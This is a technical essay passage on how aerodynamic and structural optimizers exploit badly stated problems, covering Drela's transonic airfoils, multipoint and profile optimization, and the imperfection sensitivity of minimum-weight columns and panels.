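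### A transonic airfoil at one Mach number

Drela's second starting point was the RAE 2822 airfoil at Mach 0.74 and a lift coefficient of 0.733. At that speed, a shock had formed over the wing and drag had begun to rise, but the shock was not yet strong enough to separate the flow. The airfoil was inefficient under these conditions, so a large improvement was to be expected.

The first problem statement was to minimize drag at that Mach number and lift, with fixed angles at the leading and trailing edges and a thickness of 12.06% of the chord at one point, 35% of the way back. The optimizer reduced drag by 40%. It kept the thickness at that point but made the wing considerably thinner, on average, over the rest of the spar box, the wide hollow beam that carries the load in a jet transport's wing. The airfoil was therefore no longer suitable for such an aircraft.

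Strength was again missing from the objective, although this time the designer had tried to account for it by constraining the airfoil's thickness at 35% of its chord. Thickness at a single point is a good proxy for strength in ordinary airfoils, because a wing that is thick there is normally thick nearby as well. The optimizer satisfied the constraint exactly, but without the usual thickness nearby, so the proxy no longer indicated strength.

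Drela replaced it with a limit on strain, the amount by which the wing's skin stretches when the wing bends. For a standard bending load and material, the strain at a point on the skin is

ε = (y − y₀) / ∮ (y − y₀)² t ds

where y is the height of that point, y₀ is the height at which the skin neither stretches nor shrinks, and t is the thickness of the skin. The integral adds up the contributions from all the skin around the box. If the box becomes twice as deep, the numerator doubles but the denominator quadruples, so the strain halves. Drela required an average strain (the root mean square) of 14.26 over the skin between 15% and 65% of the chord. In effect this fixed the average depth of the box.

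With 40 degrees of freedom, the optimizer satisfied the new constraint by keeping a reasonable thickness across the spar box, but it cut a deep hollow into the underside of the wing just in front of the box and a shallower one behind it. The strain formula treats those parts of the wing as structurally irrelevant. The front hollow helped the wing produce lift from its lower surface, but Drela doubted that it was practical.

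At Mach 0.74, the shock vanished and the drag coefficient fell 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112. Drela called the improvement "partially illusory" because most of it lay close to Mach 0.74. At lower Mach numbers, the new airfoil had considerably more drag than the original.

A gentle bump halfway along the upper surface had removed the shock. Air speeds up past the speed of sound over the front of the wing, and the bump let it slow down gradually before reaching the back, instead of abruptly in a shock. The optimizer had also flattened the surface ahead of the bump. At lower Mach numbers, the air sped up too much over this flattened part, then slowed abruptly in a strong shock. Above Mach 0.74, the air accelerated past the bump instead, which also produced a strong shock, and drag rose rapidly.

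This optimization also left out conditions the airfoil would meet in use, but here they were other Mach numbers rather than other lift values. The effect was less extreme than on the Daedalus airfoil, which lost almost all of its gain away from the chosen condition.

### Why shock-free flow is fragile

Mason (2006) notes in *Transonic Aerodynamics of Airfoils and Wings* that an airfoil can usually be free of shocks at only one combination of Mach number and lift. An objective that covers only one such combination therefore rewards the optimizer for finding a shock-free flow that will almost certainly disappear when the pilot changes speed.

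A mathematical result explains part of this. Leading scientists had disagreed since the 1930s about whether an airfoil could fly without shocks over a range of transonic speeds, until the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz settled the question in the 1950s. *Morawetz's Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Transonic Flows* (Chen, 2023) recounts how she did it. She began with a symmetrical airfoil that has a smooth, shock-free flow at some transonic speed, then considered an arbitrary change to the part of its surface where the air moves faster than sound, including the point where it moves fastest. However small the change, a smooth flow no longer exists at that speed. Later work extended the result to changes in speed and to asymmetrical airfoils.

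The theorem covers two of the omissions, a missing condition of use (a change in speed) and a missing fact about the world (a manufacturing error). Either the change or the error brings back a shock that the optimizer had eliminated.

Chen reports that Garabedian and Korn showed in 1971 that small changes to a smooth flow may produce only weak shocks, at least in potential flow, a simplified model of the air. A wing that is slightly off the shock-free shape might therefore have only slightly more drag. The strong shocks in Drela's calculations appeared at speeds further from Mach 0.74, and they came from specific features of the shape, the flattened front and the bump.

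Designers responded to Morawetz's work by aiming for weak shocks over a useful range of speeds instead of no shock at one speed. Richard Whitcomb of NASA, who developed a successful family of transonic airfoils in the late 1960s, relied mainly on wind-tunnel experiments. Mason lists Whitcomb's four design guidelines. The first is that the flow should still behave well at a Mach number 0.025 below the design value, so it covers the off-design performance that the one-point objective left out.

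### Two and four Mach numbers

Drela next gave the optimizer two Mach numbers, 0.68 with a weight of one third and 0.74 with a weight of two thirds. The optimizer put a bump at the shock position for each Mach number. Drag did not improve above Mach 0.74, where the objective included no Mach numbers.

The last version used four.

| Mach number | Weight in the objective |
|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1/7 |
| 0.71 | 1/7 |
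| 0.74 | 2/7 |
| 0.76 | 3/7 |

Drela gave the most weight to a speed higher than any in the earlier runs, to reduce drag at the top of the range. This produced the most successful airfoil in the study. He considered it an attractive improvement on the RAE 2822, mainly because it could fly faster before its drag rose steeply.

The upper surface looked smooth but had four slight bumps, one for each Mach number. At Mach 0.76, the calculated flow showed waves spreading from the three forward bumps, which served no purpose at that speed. The bumps did much less harm than those on the Daedalus airfoil. Drela attributed them to the limited number of conditions used, and suggested that this number may have to grow with the number of degrees of freedom.

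Three other defects remained. The underside was still hollow near the front, the last tenth of the wing was rather thin, and the pitching moment had become more negative. The pitching moment had shifted in the same direction on the Daedalus airfoil, where Drela learned to hold it fixed, but the constraints for the transonic airfoil did not include it. Adding flight conditions to the optimization had fixed the failures caused by leaving them out, but it did not supply the other requirements that were still missing.

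### The wrong problem, solved correctly

Drela concluded that the optimizer gave the "demonstrably correct answer" to a badly stated problem when it produced the one-point Daedalus airfoil, and the same conclusion applies to the other airfoils. The one-point problem included several real structural requirements but still did not describe what the aircraft needed. This was not obvious beforehand, even though the person writing the problem had designed the original airfoil.

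The defects were easy to find afterward. A drag polar or a plot of drag against Mach number showed how narrow the gains were, and the hollows were visible in the airfoil's outline. Both checks depended on the designer knowing what else to look at. Any aerodynamicist would think of plotting drag at other speeds, but recognizing the thin spar box as a defect required knowing how a jet's wing carries its load.

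Drela still considered optimization worthwhile and described four situations in which it helps:

- A designer has run out of ideas. The optimizer quickly shows which changes might improve the airfoil, even if nobody would build its final shape.
- The design must meet some unusual requirement from outside aerodynamics. If the designer can state it precisely, as with the strain limit, the optimizer can show how to improve the airfoil while meeting it.
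- The aircraft really does have several important operating points, so the designer would have to examine them all anyway.
- Outside requirements leave only a few degrees of freedom, which makes small, harmful bumps less likely.

For problems with only one important operating point, Drela often preferred traditional inverse methods, in which the designer chooses how the pressure should vary along the surface and the computer finds a shape that produces it. An experienced designer would not choose pressures that correspond to a surface with six bumps, so the designer's judgment about what a good airfoil looks like guides the design from the start, without anyone having to express it as a constraint.

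### Calculated flows, flat shapes and local optima

All of the optimized airfoils were evaluated only in simulation. Drela compared the calculated pressures on the original RAE 2822 with measurements, but reported no tests of the new shapes. Their gains depend on the exact placement of small features, so a small error in the calculated flow could greatly affect those gains.

At NASA, Milholen and Owens deliberately designed bumps to weaken the shock on a transonic airfoil, partly with the same two programs that Drela had used. *On the Application of Contour Bumps for Transonic Drag Reduction* (2005) reports the results. The bumps were about half a percent of the chord high. At Mach 0.78 and a lift coefficient of 0.70, they reduced the calculated drag by 12% to 15%. Below Mach 0.77, or below a lift coefficient of 0.5, the same bumps increased drag. Like Drela's calculations, these show that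 a misplaced bump can be harmful, but the benefit was not always limited to a narrow range of conditions. At a lift coefficient of 0.80, one bump reduced drag by 22%, more than at its design condition. Milholen and Owens suggested that a bump that could move with the shock and change its height would avoid the penalties.

In Milholen and Owens's wind tunnel test, the shock formed at about 65% of the chord instead of the calculated 77%. This difference of 12% of the chord put the shock ahead of the bumps, where they could not act on it, so Milholen and Owens could not evaluate them. They improvised a new bump at the right place by gluing a wire to the airfoil and covering it with thin steel. The new bump visibly weakened the shock, but the measured drag rose. After they allowed for a suspected difference in Mach number between the two tests, the drag appeared to have fallen by about 9%. They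 thought interference from the tunnel walls was the most likely reason for the displaced shock, so the calculation may have been right for open air.

An optimizer can also exploit errors in the calculation itself. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test problems for aerodynamic optimizers, tested several methods on maximizing the ratio of lift to drag at one condition, using the NeuralFoil network to predict both. Without enforced constraints, the search moved toward thin, strongly curved airfoils for which the network had almost no confidence and predicted meaningless ratios of 400 to 700. With the constraints enforced, including a minimum confidence level, four methods reached a ratio of about 360. XFOIL, the conventional program whose results were used to train the network, gave about 327 for the same airfoils, or 9% less.

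On the six-point Daedalus problem, the network and XFOIL differed by no more than 0.5% for the four best designs. The comparison with the single-condition task can't show whether the additional conditions or the different objective led to this closer agreement. The additional conditions could explain it, because an airfoil that exploits an error at one lift may gain nothing from it at five others. So could the different objective, because dividing lift by drag magnifies any error in a small drag.

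Both of Drela's examples were two-dimensional airfoils. A real wing has a tip, and its cross-section usually changes along its length. Drela saw no reason to hope that whole wings would avoid the problem, and *Multiobjective Aerodynamic Design Optimization of the NASA Common Research Model* (2025) reports a similar conflict between two cruise conditions on a three-dimensional wing.

An optimizer that moves downhill in small steps can stop at a local optimum, a design better than all its neighbors but not the best one available. Drela claimed only a local optimum for the one-point Daedalus problem. When Fazliani and colleagues tried a range of methods on the six-point problem, two found no airfoil that met the constraints. Five others, which work in different ways, produced designs, and four of those reached essentially the same airfoil. The fifth, Bayesian optimization, produced a thicker,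 more curved airfoil with more drag. One of the four methods that agreed also failed in 3 of its 40 attempts, because it started near shapes that violated the constraints and could not move away from them.

That agreement makes it less likely that the six-point solution is an artifact of one search method, although these searches used only 18 shape variables and so did not test Drela's 90-variable solution. In the one-point problem, a better search would find an airfoil with even less drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25, but nothing in the objective would keep drag low at 1.0 or 1.5.

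## Minimum-weight structures that fail from small imperfections

Light structures often fail by buckling, and for some of them a tiny departure from the perfect shape assumed in the calculation removes much of their strength.

### Why light structures buckle in several ways at once

A plastic ruler standing on end stays straight under a light push, then bows sideways once the push reaches a certain size. The plastic has not broken and could take far more compression. Buckling is this change from shortening to bending. A straight column that is hinged at both ends buckles at the load

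N = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the column's length, and I is larger when the material lies farther from the column's center line. The shape in which a structure buckles is a buckling mode. Most structures have many modes, each with its own load, and a perfect structure buckles in the mode with the lowest one.

The engineer van der Neut studied a column with two important buckling modes. *Erosion of Interactive Buckling Load of Thin-Walled Steel Bar Members* (Dubina and Ungureanu, 2014) describes it as a square box in which two opposite walls, the flanges, carry the load and the other two only hold them apart. The whole column can bow sideways (overall buckling), or the flanges can ripple while the column stays straight (local buckling).

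Suppose the column's length and weight are fixed. Making the box wider then makes the flanges thinner. The overall buckling load rises with the square of the width, but the local one falls with its fourth power. If both loads are 100 kilonewtons (kN) at some width, the formulas give these values on either side of it:

| Width of the box | Overall buckling load (kN) | Local buckling load (kN) | Perfect column buckles at (kN) |
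|---|---|---|---|
| 10% narrower | 81 | 152 | 81 |
| Balanced | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% wider | 121 | 68 | 68 |

A column is strongest for its weight when its two buckling modes occur at the same load. At any other width, it has more material than it needs to resist one of the modes, and the optimizer can remove the excess or use it better elsewhere.

The same thing happens in larger structures. *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel* (Lillico, Butler and colleagues) explains that optimizing an aircraft panel against initial buckling typically makes its local and overall buckling loads almost equal. *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members* (Peek and Triantafyllidis) notes that engineers often optimize trusses so that several members reach their buckling loads together, and each of those members adds a buckling mode.

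In *Topology optimization with buckling constraints*, Prabha and Kumar (2026) counted the coincident buckling modes in designs where a computer had chosen where to put material and where to leave holes. The usual methods only approximate the best design, so buckling loads that should coincide can come out far apart, which makes the coincident modes hard to count. They therefore searched near each optimized design for one in which these loads did coincide, and found three coincident modes in a reinforced wall and four in a plate under shear.

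The failure modes of a minimum-weight structure tend to occur at the same load, but not always. For example, if a supplier sells sheet metal in only four thicknesses, the optimizer may be unable to remove all the spare strength against one of the modes.

### How two harmless modes become dangerous together

The Augusti column is a classic example of two interacting modes. A rigid rod of length L stands on a hinge and carries a load P on its top. Two springs hold it upright. One resists leaning north and the other east, each with a torque of k times the angle of lean.

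If the rod leans only north, by an angle θ, the spring balances the load when

P = (k/L) · θ / sin θ

The rod starts to lean at P = k/L, and the load needed to lean it further rises slightly, reaching 101.5% of k/L at 0.3 radians (17 degrees). The lean is a warning, and the rod keeps holding its load. The same is true when the rod leans only east.

If the rod leans north and east by the same angle θ, the balance becomes

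P = (k/L) · 2θ√(cos 2θ) / sin 2θ

Now the load the rod can hold falls as it leans, to 96.5% of k/L at 0.3 radians and 87% at 0.5. This is because leaning both ways stores exactly twice as much energy in the springs as leaning one way, but the top of the rod drops slightly more than twice as far. The rod can't hold the load that started it leaning, so it collapses.

Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, point out that the Augusti column is stable after buckling when its two buckling loads are far apart. As the loads approach each other, a second buckling follows the first and makes the column highly unstable. A designer dividing a fixed total stiffness between the column's two springs would get the highest buckling load by making the springs equally stiff, but this also makes the two buckling loads equal and the column unstable.

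The modes of van der Neut's column interact because rippling in the flanges reduces the column's resistance to bowing. A rippled flange still carries load, but it resists further compression with only about 41% of its original stiffness. When the column bows, the flange on the inside of the curve keeps this reduced stiffness, while the one on the outside unloads and recovers its full stiffness, leaving the column with 58% of its original resistance to bending. If the overall buckling load was only just high enough before the flanges rippled, it is now far too low, and the column collapses explosively.

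A much shorter column has spare overall strength. Below 64% of the balanced column's length, it can carry more load after its flanges ripple. Between 64% and 76%, it stays stable when the flanges ripple, and between 76% and 100% it collapses.

A real panel or column starts to bend before it reaches its buckling load. According to *Interaction of local and general buckling*, an imperfect stiffened plate bends as soon as any load is applied. Bending compresses part of the skin more than the rest, so that part buckles early and loses stiffness. Van der Neut calculated the resulting loss of strength in columns whose flanges start out slightly rippled. Ripples a fifth as high as the flange is thick reduced the balanced column's strength by 30%, and columns with well-separated modes lost less.

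### Koiter's relation between imperfection and lost strength

In a doctoral thesis of 1945, the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how the strength of a structure depends on small imperfections. Let P₁ be the buckling load of the perfect structure, Δ the size of the imperfection, and q the distance the structure has moved in its buckling shape. For a structure that becomes unstable whichever way it buckles, the load it can hold is approximately

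P/P₁ = 1 − Δ/q − bq²

where b describes how quickly the load falls after buckling. This is a special case of a formula in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2025). As the structure deflects, the term Δ/q shrinks and the term bq² grows, so the load rises to a peak and then drops. The peak comes at q = (Δ/2b)^(1/3), where the fraction of strength lost is

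1 − P_max/P₁ = 3b^(1/3) · (Δ/2)^(2/3)

For the Augusti column, b is 1/3. If the rod initially leans 0.01 radians in each direction, or one centimeter per meter of height, the relation gives a loss of 6.1%, and solving the full equation gives 6.2%. With a lean of 0.001 radians, the loss is 1.3%, so making the rod ten times straighter leaves more than a fifth of the loss. Careful manufacture is therefore a weak defense, because the smallest imperfections do the most damage for their size.

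Kouhia and colleagues derived the same two-thirds power for a compressed column. Peek and Triantafyllidis found it for trusses whose members are slightly curved or joined off-center. Misplaced joints and members of the wrong length had a smaller effect, at most proportional to the size of the error.

Some structures can carry less load after buckling one way and more after buckling the other. For these, −aq replaces −bq² in the formula, and the loss from an imperfection in the weaker direction is 2√(aΔ), so an imperfection a hundred times smaller still causes a tenth of the loss. If the load rises after buckling in either direction, b is negative, the curve has no peak, and small imperfections do little harm.

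The relation measures an imperfection by a single number, which can mislead. Imperfections can cut the strength of a thin cylinder under end loads by a factor of five or more. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) reports that deeper or larger dents are not necessarily more harmful. Even among dents described by only two numbers, no obvious measure of size ranked them by how much they weakened the cylinder. An engineer who includes imperfections in an optimization problem must therefore choose their shapes as well as their sizes.

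### Does optimization generate instability?

In 1972, the British engineer J. M. T. Thompson warned in *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability* that minimizing a structure's weight can make it unusually sensitive to imperfections. He and Giles Hunt repeated the warning in 1974 in *Dangers of Structural Optimization*. They argued that minimizing weight makes different buckling modes occur at nearly the same load, and that the interaction between these modes causes the sensitivity. Naive optimization, in this sense, means treating the buckling loads of a perfect structure as the strength of the real one.

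Other engineers accepted the warning. In *Buckling of Shells* (1981), a survey for designers, Bushnell treated interaction between buckling modes as a consequence of optimizing structures that are likely to buckle. In *Stability and Optimization of Structures* (2007), Ohsaki and Ikeda repeated the phrase "danger of naive optimization" and found it ironic that attempts to optimize performance produce dangerous structures.

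Ferrari and Sigmund tested modern optimized designs in simulation. They used an optimizer to design the stiffest possible column from a grid of 1,504 bars, using a quarter of the available material. They then tested each design under the main load plus a sideways push one-thousandth as large, which the optimization had not included. The table gives the results for bars joined by hinges. Flexibility measures how far the column gives under its load, so lower is better.

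| Design | Calculated buckling load (kN) | Load at failure, as a share of the calculated load | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform starting design | 6.9 | No failure up to 105% | 151 |
| Stiffness only | 1.1 | 108% | 31 |
| Buckling load of at least 6.9 kN | 6.9 | 90% | 32 |
| Buckling load of at least 13.9 kN | 13.9 | 88% | 33 |
| Limits on behavior after buckling | 25.6 | 108% | 38 |

When the objective included only stiffness, the optimizer gathered the bars into a few long struts near the center, and the buckling load fell by 84%. Buckling strength was an omitted variable that required some of the same material as stiffness. Requiring a minimum buckling load fixed this, but the designs that met the requirement failed 10% to 12% below their calculated strength. The design in the fourth row failed suddenly, at its foot. The uniform column had no such weakness, so here the optimization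 did create the sensitivity to imperfections.

However, the column with a calculated load of 13.9 kN still carried about 12.2 kN, roughly twice as much as the column designed for 6.9 kN. When Ferrari and Sigmund joined the bars rigidly, which is often closer to how builders connect them, the designs failed only 1% to 2% below the calculated load.

The last row comes from adding two constraints that keep the load from falling just after buckling. The optimizer then spread the material over more bars, and the column was no longer sensitive to small imperfections. But it was about 20% more flexible than the column optimized for stiffness alone, or 37% more flexible with rigid joints. Other engineers design against the worst possible imperfection or against random ones, as Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025) do in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*.

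A second example in the same study supports the thesis less well. Before optimization, an L-shaped frame failed about 13% below its calculated buckling load. After optimization with a required minimum buckling load, it failed about 10% below the calculated load. The frame is sensitive because of its lopsided shape, and the optimizer neither created nor removed that sensitivity.

### Where the thesis fails

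Dubina and Ungureanu point out that the loss of strength is greatest where modes coincide, but the strength that remains is usually still greatest there. A design that is sensitive to imperfections can therefore be stronger than a safe-looking alternative of the same weight, provided the engineer doesn't count on its full calculated load.

This comparison can be close. The balanced box column would carry 70 kN after losing 30%. The column that is 10% narrower starts at 81 kN and loses less, so it might well carry more. The best real column may therefore be near the point of coincidence but not exactly on it.

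Dubina and Ungureanu describe a ranking in which interaction between buckling modes is weak if it removes up to 10% of the calculated load, moderate up to 30%, strong up to 50%, and very strong beyond that. Safety factors in ordinary design codes can cover the weak and moderate cases. Columns built up from several parts are usually moderate, while thin-walled columns that combine local and overall buckling lose 30% or more and need special analysis.

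Optimization can also reduce sensitivity to imperfections. Ohsaki and Ikeda describe an optimized truss dome that is less sensitive than a non-optimal one. In *Enhancing the Performance of Slender Structures with Geometric Constraints*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues started with a small aluminum frame sized to become unstable at the same load that would make its material fail, 570 newtons. They regarded it as optimal because it had no spare strength. Bending its members slightly in advance, toward a shape they knew to be stable, removed the instability and, if the change was small enough, raised the failure load, so the frame had been optimal only among frames with straight members.

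With the smallest change that worked, a slight manufacturing error in the wrong direction could bring the instability back. The frame with the highest calculated strength was again the most fragile, so Zhu and colleagues recommended a somewhat larger change.

### Laboratory tests of panels that buckle early

Aircraft engineers have long used panels whose skin buckles in service while the stiffeners keep carrying the load. Lillico and colleagues optimized such a panel to carry 69 kN at minimum mass, then built four of them. They allowed local buckling, assuming that the skin between the stiffeners would buckle at 60% of that load and afterward keep half its stiffness. They also assumed that the whole panel was bowed by one five-hundredth of its length, about a millimeter, in either direction.

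| Panel | Skin buckled at (kN) | Panel failed at (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 72.0 |
| B | 37 | 71.6 |
| C | 41 | 74.0 |
| D | 46 | 77.0 |

All four panels carried 4% to 12% more than the design load, even though three were bowed in the weaker direction. Unlike a naive optimizer, this one had set the skin's buckling load far below the panel's failure load and had allowed for the stiffness the skin would lose once it rippled.

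The tests have limits. The available sheet thicknesses, the test rig and other practical requirements left the optimizer little freedom. It could not satisfy all these requirements at once, so the engineers had to choose among several results by judgment. The requirements also made the panel 7% heavier than one designed without them. A more detailed simulation had predicted that a panel bowed in the weaker direction would fail at 65.4 kN, below the design load, so the margin was not large.

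Panels C and D still failed through an interaction between the rippled skin and overall bending. Panel D, the strongest, lost 68% of its load when it failed, while panel A lost only 14%. Modeling the imperfection gave the engineers a reliable strength estimate, but it did not ensure that a panel would keep most of its load when it failed.

### What happens when imperfection enters the problem

Kouhia and colleagues studied a problem small enough to solve almost by hand. A cantilever column, fixed at its foot and free at its top, has length L and a square cross-section of width b, and must carry a given load. The optimizer chooses the width and the material's yield strength (the stress at which it deforms permanently) to minimize cost, defined as yield strength times volume.

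In the naive version of the problem, the load must not crush the column or exceed the buckling load of a perfectly straight one. Kouhia and colleagues chose the design that reaches both limits exactly. For one of their loads, this column is 20 times as long as it is wide.

In the naive problem, doubling the cross-section's area and halving the yield strength leaves the cost unchanged, and the new column still meets both constraints. The two designs do differ under the equations for a more realistic column, which include a slight initial tilt and account for a heavily compressed material having less strength left to resist bending.

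| Area | Yield strength | Load carried if straight | Load carried if tilted by 0.001 radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive design | Naive design | 62% of the required load | 55% |
| 2 times | ½ | 88% | 83% |
| 4 times | ¼ | 97% | 94% |

The model treats the whole column as a rigid bar on one flexible joint. It also assumes that compression softens the joint from the start, which probably exaggerates the loss for a straight column. Even with these simplifications, it is clear that three columns with the same naive score have very different strengths, and that the one that exactly meets both limits is the weakest.

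Kouhia and colleagues then included imperfection in the problem. They minimized a weighted sum of cost and imperfection sensitivity, and required that a column tilted by 0.005 radians carry the load. The optimizer always chose the weakest material allowed and made the column as thick as necessary. The new problem had pushed a different variable to its limit. This design may suit a building, but the cost formula doesn't penalize weight or bulk, so an aircraft designer would also need to add penalties for them.

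### The Bucharest dome

A lattice dome in Bucharest, 307 feet (94 meters) across, collapsed in 1963. Peek and Triantafyllidis write that it failed at an estimated 40% of the theoretical buckling load of a perfect dome. They cite it as an example of how sensitive lattice structures can be to imperfections. Experiments on other lattice domes confirmed that this sensitivity can be high.

Neither account of the collapse reports that anyone had optimized the dome or that its buckling modes coincided because of an effort to save weight, so the collapse is not evidence that optimization is dangerous.

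The dome's collapse may not be clear evidence about imperfections either. *Membrane Forces and Buckling in Reticulated Shells* (1965), an investigation of the collapse, calculated a buckling load about one-fifth of what the designers had expected and within 10% of the load at which the dome fell. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to have come from the designers' calculation method. The 40% figure uses a different theoretical load, so it can't be combined with the one-fifth figure to show how much of the loss the imperfections caused.

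### How these failures differ from the airfoils

Drela's one-point airfoils had drag penalties only away from the design condition. A finished column, by contrast, is crooked under every load it carries, so adding more loads to the objective would not help as long as the calculation treated the column as straight.

The column becomes more sensitive to its crookedness as a side effect of bringing buckling modes together, not because the optimizer is rewarded for making it sensitive. The resulting loss is limited in these examples, ranging from 1% or 2% in a rigidly joined frame to 30% in a thin box column. This is weaker support for Russell's claim than the Daedalus airfoil that became too thin to build.

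The consequences can still be worse than those of an over-optimized airfoil. A pilot who flies such an airfoil at the wrong speed meets extra drag and can change speed, but a column with coincident buckling modes may give almost no warning before it reaches its peak load and collapses. A chart of drag against speed would have exposed the weak airfoils, whereas a chart of the perfect column's buckling loads shows only that several are equal. To find the column's actual strength, engineers have to measure how crooked real columns are, or build some and crush them, as Lillico and colleagues did with their panels.

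## Adding flight conditions and constraints to the design problem

When an airfoil works well at only one speed, the obvious remedy is to include other speeds in the design problem. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes an early version of this approach, which engineers tested in a wind tunnel at NASA Ames. The optimizer minimized drag at the design Mach number, subject to a limit on drag at a second Mach number. The resulting airfoils had low drag at the design speed and no increase in drag at lower speeds.

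A designer can also give the second speed a weight in the objective, as Drela did. The designer then has to know how much drag at that speed is worth accepting in exchange for a reduction elsewhere, whereas setting a limit requires knowing how much drag is acceptable there. Engineers measure such exchanges in drag counts, and one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001.

### How multipoint optimization works

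Multipoint optimization usually means the weighted version:

minimize w₁·C_d(M₁) + w₂·C_d(M₂) + … + w_r·C_d(M_r)

Here M₁ to M_r are the chosen Mach numbers and w₁ to w_r are their weights. The airfoil must produce a required lift at each Mach number. After the designer chooses the conditions and weights, the computer repeats four steps.

1. It calculates the airflow around the current shape at each condition, with the angle of attack that gives the required lift.
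2. At each condition it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how much the drag would change if each shape variable changed slightly.
3. It multiplies each gradient by the weight of its condition and adds the results.
4. It changes the shape in a direction that lowers the weighted total.

The search ends when the weighted gradients cancel, because no small change of shape then lowers the total.

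Most programs calculate the gradients with the adjoint method, which takes about as long as one more airflow calculation, no matter how many shape variables there are. Extra shape variables therefore add little computing time to a step, but each extra flight condition requires another airflow calculation and another gradient. This encourages designers to use many variables and few conditions, the combination that gave Drela's airfoils their bumps. *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2017) states that using more than a handful of conditions on fine computational grids takes too much computation to be practical.

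### Drela's sampling rule

Drela proposed that the number of conditions must grow in proportion to the number of degrees of freedom. For a very flexible shape, the objective would have to include nearly every condition in the flight range, which would take a great deal of computation. Drela also found no reliable way to choose the conditions or their weights in advance, though it seemed best to extend the conditions slightly beyond the flight range.

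In *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved a version of this rule. If an airfoil has m free shape variables and the weights are fixed, the optimizer needs at least m + 1 flight conditions to avoid a design tuned to those conditions. The proof assumes that an optimizer has found the best shape for r conditions, where r is no larger than m.

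1. The weighted gradients cancel, so any one of them can be worked out from the others. Together they cover at most r − 1 independent directions.
2. The shape can change in m independent directions, which is more than r − 1. At least one direction is therefore at right angles to all the gradients.
3. If the shape moves a small distance t in that direction, drag at the chosen conditions changes only in proportion to t².
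4. At some other Mach number, whose gradient is not at right angles to that direction, drag changes in proportion to t. Moving the right way reduces it.

When t is small, t² is far smaller, so the airfoil could have performed better at the other Mach number with almost no loss at the chosen ones. Adding that Mach number to the objective with any positive weight would have changed the optimal design.

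Suppose an airfoil has two shape variables, x and y. Its drag is (x − 1)² + y² and (x + 1)² + y² at the two conditions in the objective, and (y − 1)² at a third condition that the objective omits. With equal weights, the optimizer sets x and y to 0, which gives a drag of 1 at all three conditions. Raising y to 0.1 would reduce drag at the third condition to 0.81 and increase it at the other two to only 1.01, but the optimizer leaves y at 0 because the objective includes only the increase.

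The theorem proves less than Drela's results might suggest. It shows that a design based on too few conditions misses improvements that could be made at other conditions with little loss at the chosen ones. It does not show that the design is worse than the engineer's starting design or that m + 1 conditions are enough, and it does not explain the direct trade-off behind Drela's bumps. Poole and colleagues write that a mathematical argument has validated Drela's hypothesis, but tests on actual designs have produced more mixed results.

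### Profile optimization

Li and colleagues wanted to protect off-design performance with fewer conditions. Their method, profile optimization, keeps changing the weights so that the optimizer can't improve performance at one speed by worsening it at another. The "profile" is the curve of an airfoil's drag against Mach number at a fixed lift. Each round has five steps.

1. Divide the drag at each chosen Mach number by its current value, so that every condition has a score of 1.
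2. Use the gradients to look for a small change of shape that makes the highest score as low as possible. If the highest score falls to 0.95, drag has fallen by at least 5% at every chosen Mach number.
3. Adjust the size of the permitted change until the predicted reduction equals a fixed percentage, which was 5% in the tests.
4. If several changes would achieve that reduction, take the smallest. This keeps the airfoil close to the original, where designers have more confidence in the calculations.
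5. Calculate the flow around the new shape. Stop if drag rose at any chosen Mach number and the total reduction was below 0.3%. Otherwise, reset every score to 1 and begin another round.

Li and colleagues started from the NACA 0012, a symmetrical airfoil, and gave the optimizer 20 shape variables. They used four Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8, although by their own theorem they needed at least 21 if the weights were fixed. They then calculated the drag of each finished airfoil at 24 Mach numbers in the same range.

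| Method | Smallest reduction at any Mach number | Largest reduction | Reduction in total drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile optimization | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |
| Multipoint, fixed Mach numbers | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Multipoint, Mach numbers shifted at random each round | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |

The profile method gave a smooth drag curve. The curve from ordinary multipoint optimization dipped at each of the four chosen Mach numbers, as Drela's work would predict, but it was lower than the profile method's curve across the range, so the airfoil was better despite the dips. The profile method required drag to fall at every chosen Mach number in every round, and it found no way to reach the better shapes under that requirement.

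This result shows that an optimizer can use far fewer conditions than the theorem requires and still improve an airfoil at all the speeds between them. It does not refute Drela, because the two starting points were so different. The NACA 0012 performed so badly under these conditions that an optimizer could improve it at every speed, whereas Drela's Daedalus airfoil began as an expert's refined design. The simulation also left out friction, so it could not produce the separation bubbles that the Daedalus bumps filled.

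The dips also appeared late. The multipoint airfoil's drag curve had none after 25 of about 32 rounds, so a designer who stopped there would have avoided them.

A practical advantage of profile optimization was that it produced nearly the same airfoil with three, four or eight Mach numbers, with differences of at most 2.6%. But it could not guarantee lower drag at every Mach number. When Li and colleagues halved the required lift, the NACA 0012 was already almost optimal at the lower Mach numbers, and the new airfoil had slightly more drag near Mach 0.73 but much less above 0.75.

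### A wing with 720 shape variables

The gap between the number of variables and the number of conditions is much larger for a whole wing. In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, Lyu, Kenway and Martins optimized the wing of the Common Research Model, a NASA design for an airliner about the size of a Boeing 777. The optimizer could move 720 control points up or down. It had to keep the wing's internal volume, limit its pitching moment, and leave at least 25% of the original thickness at each of 750 places.

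Optimizing for one flight condition, Mach 0.85 at a lift coefficient of 0.5, cut drag by 8.5%, from 199.7 counts to 182.8, and eliminated the shock. Experienced aerodynamicists had designed the original, but for use with a fuselage, which this calculation left out.

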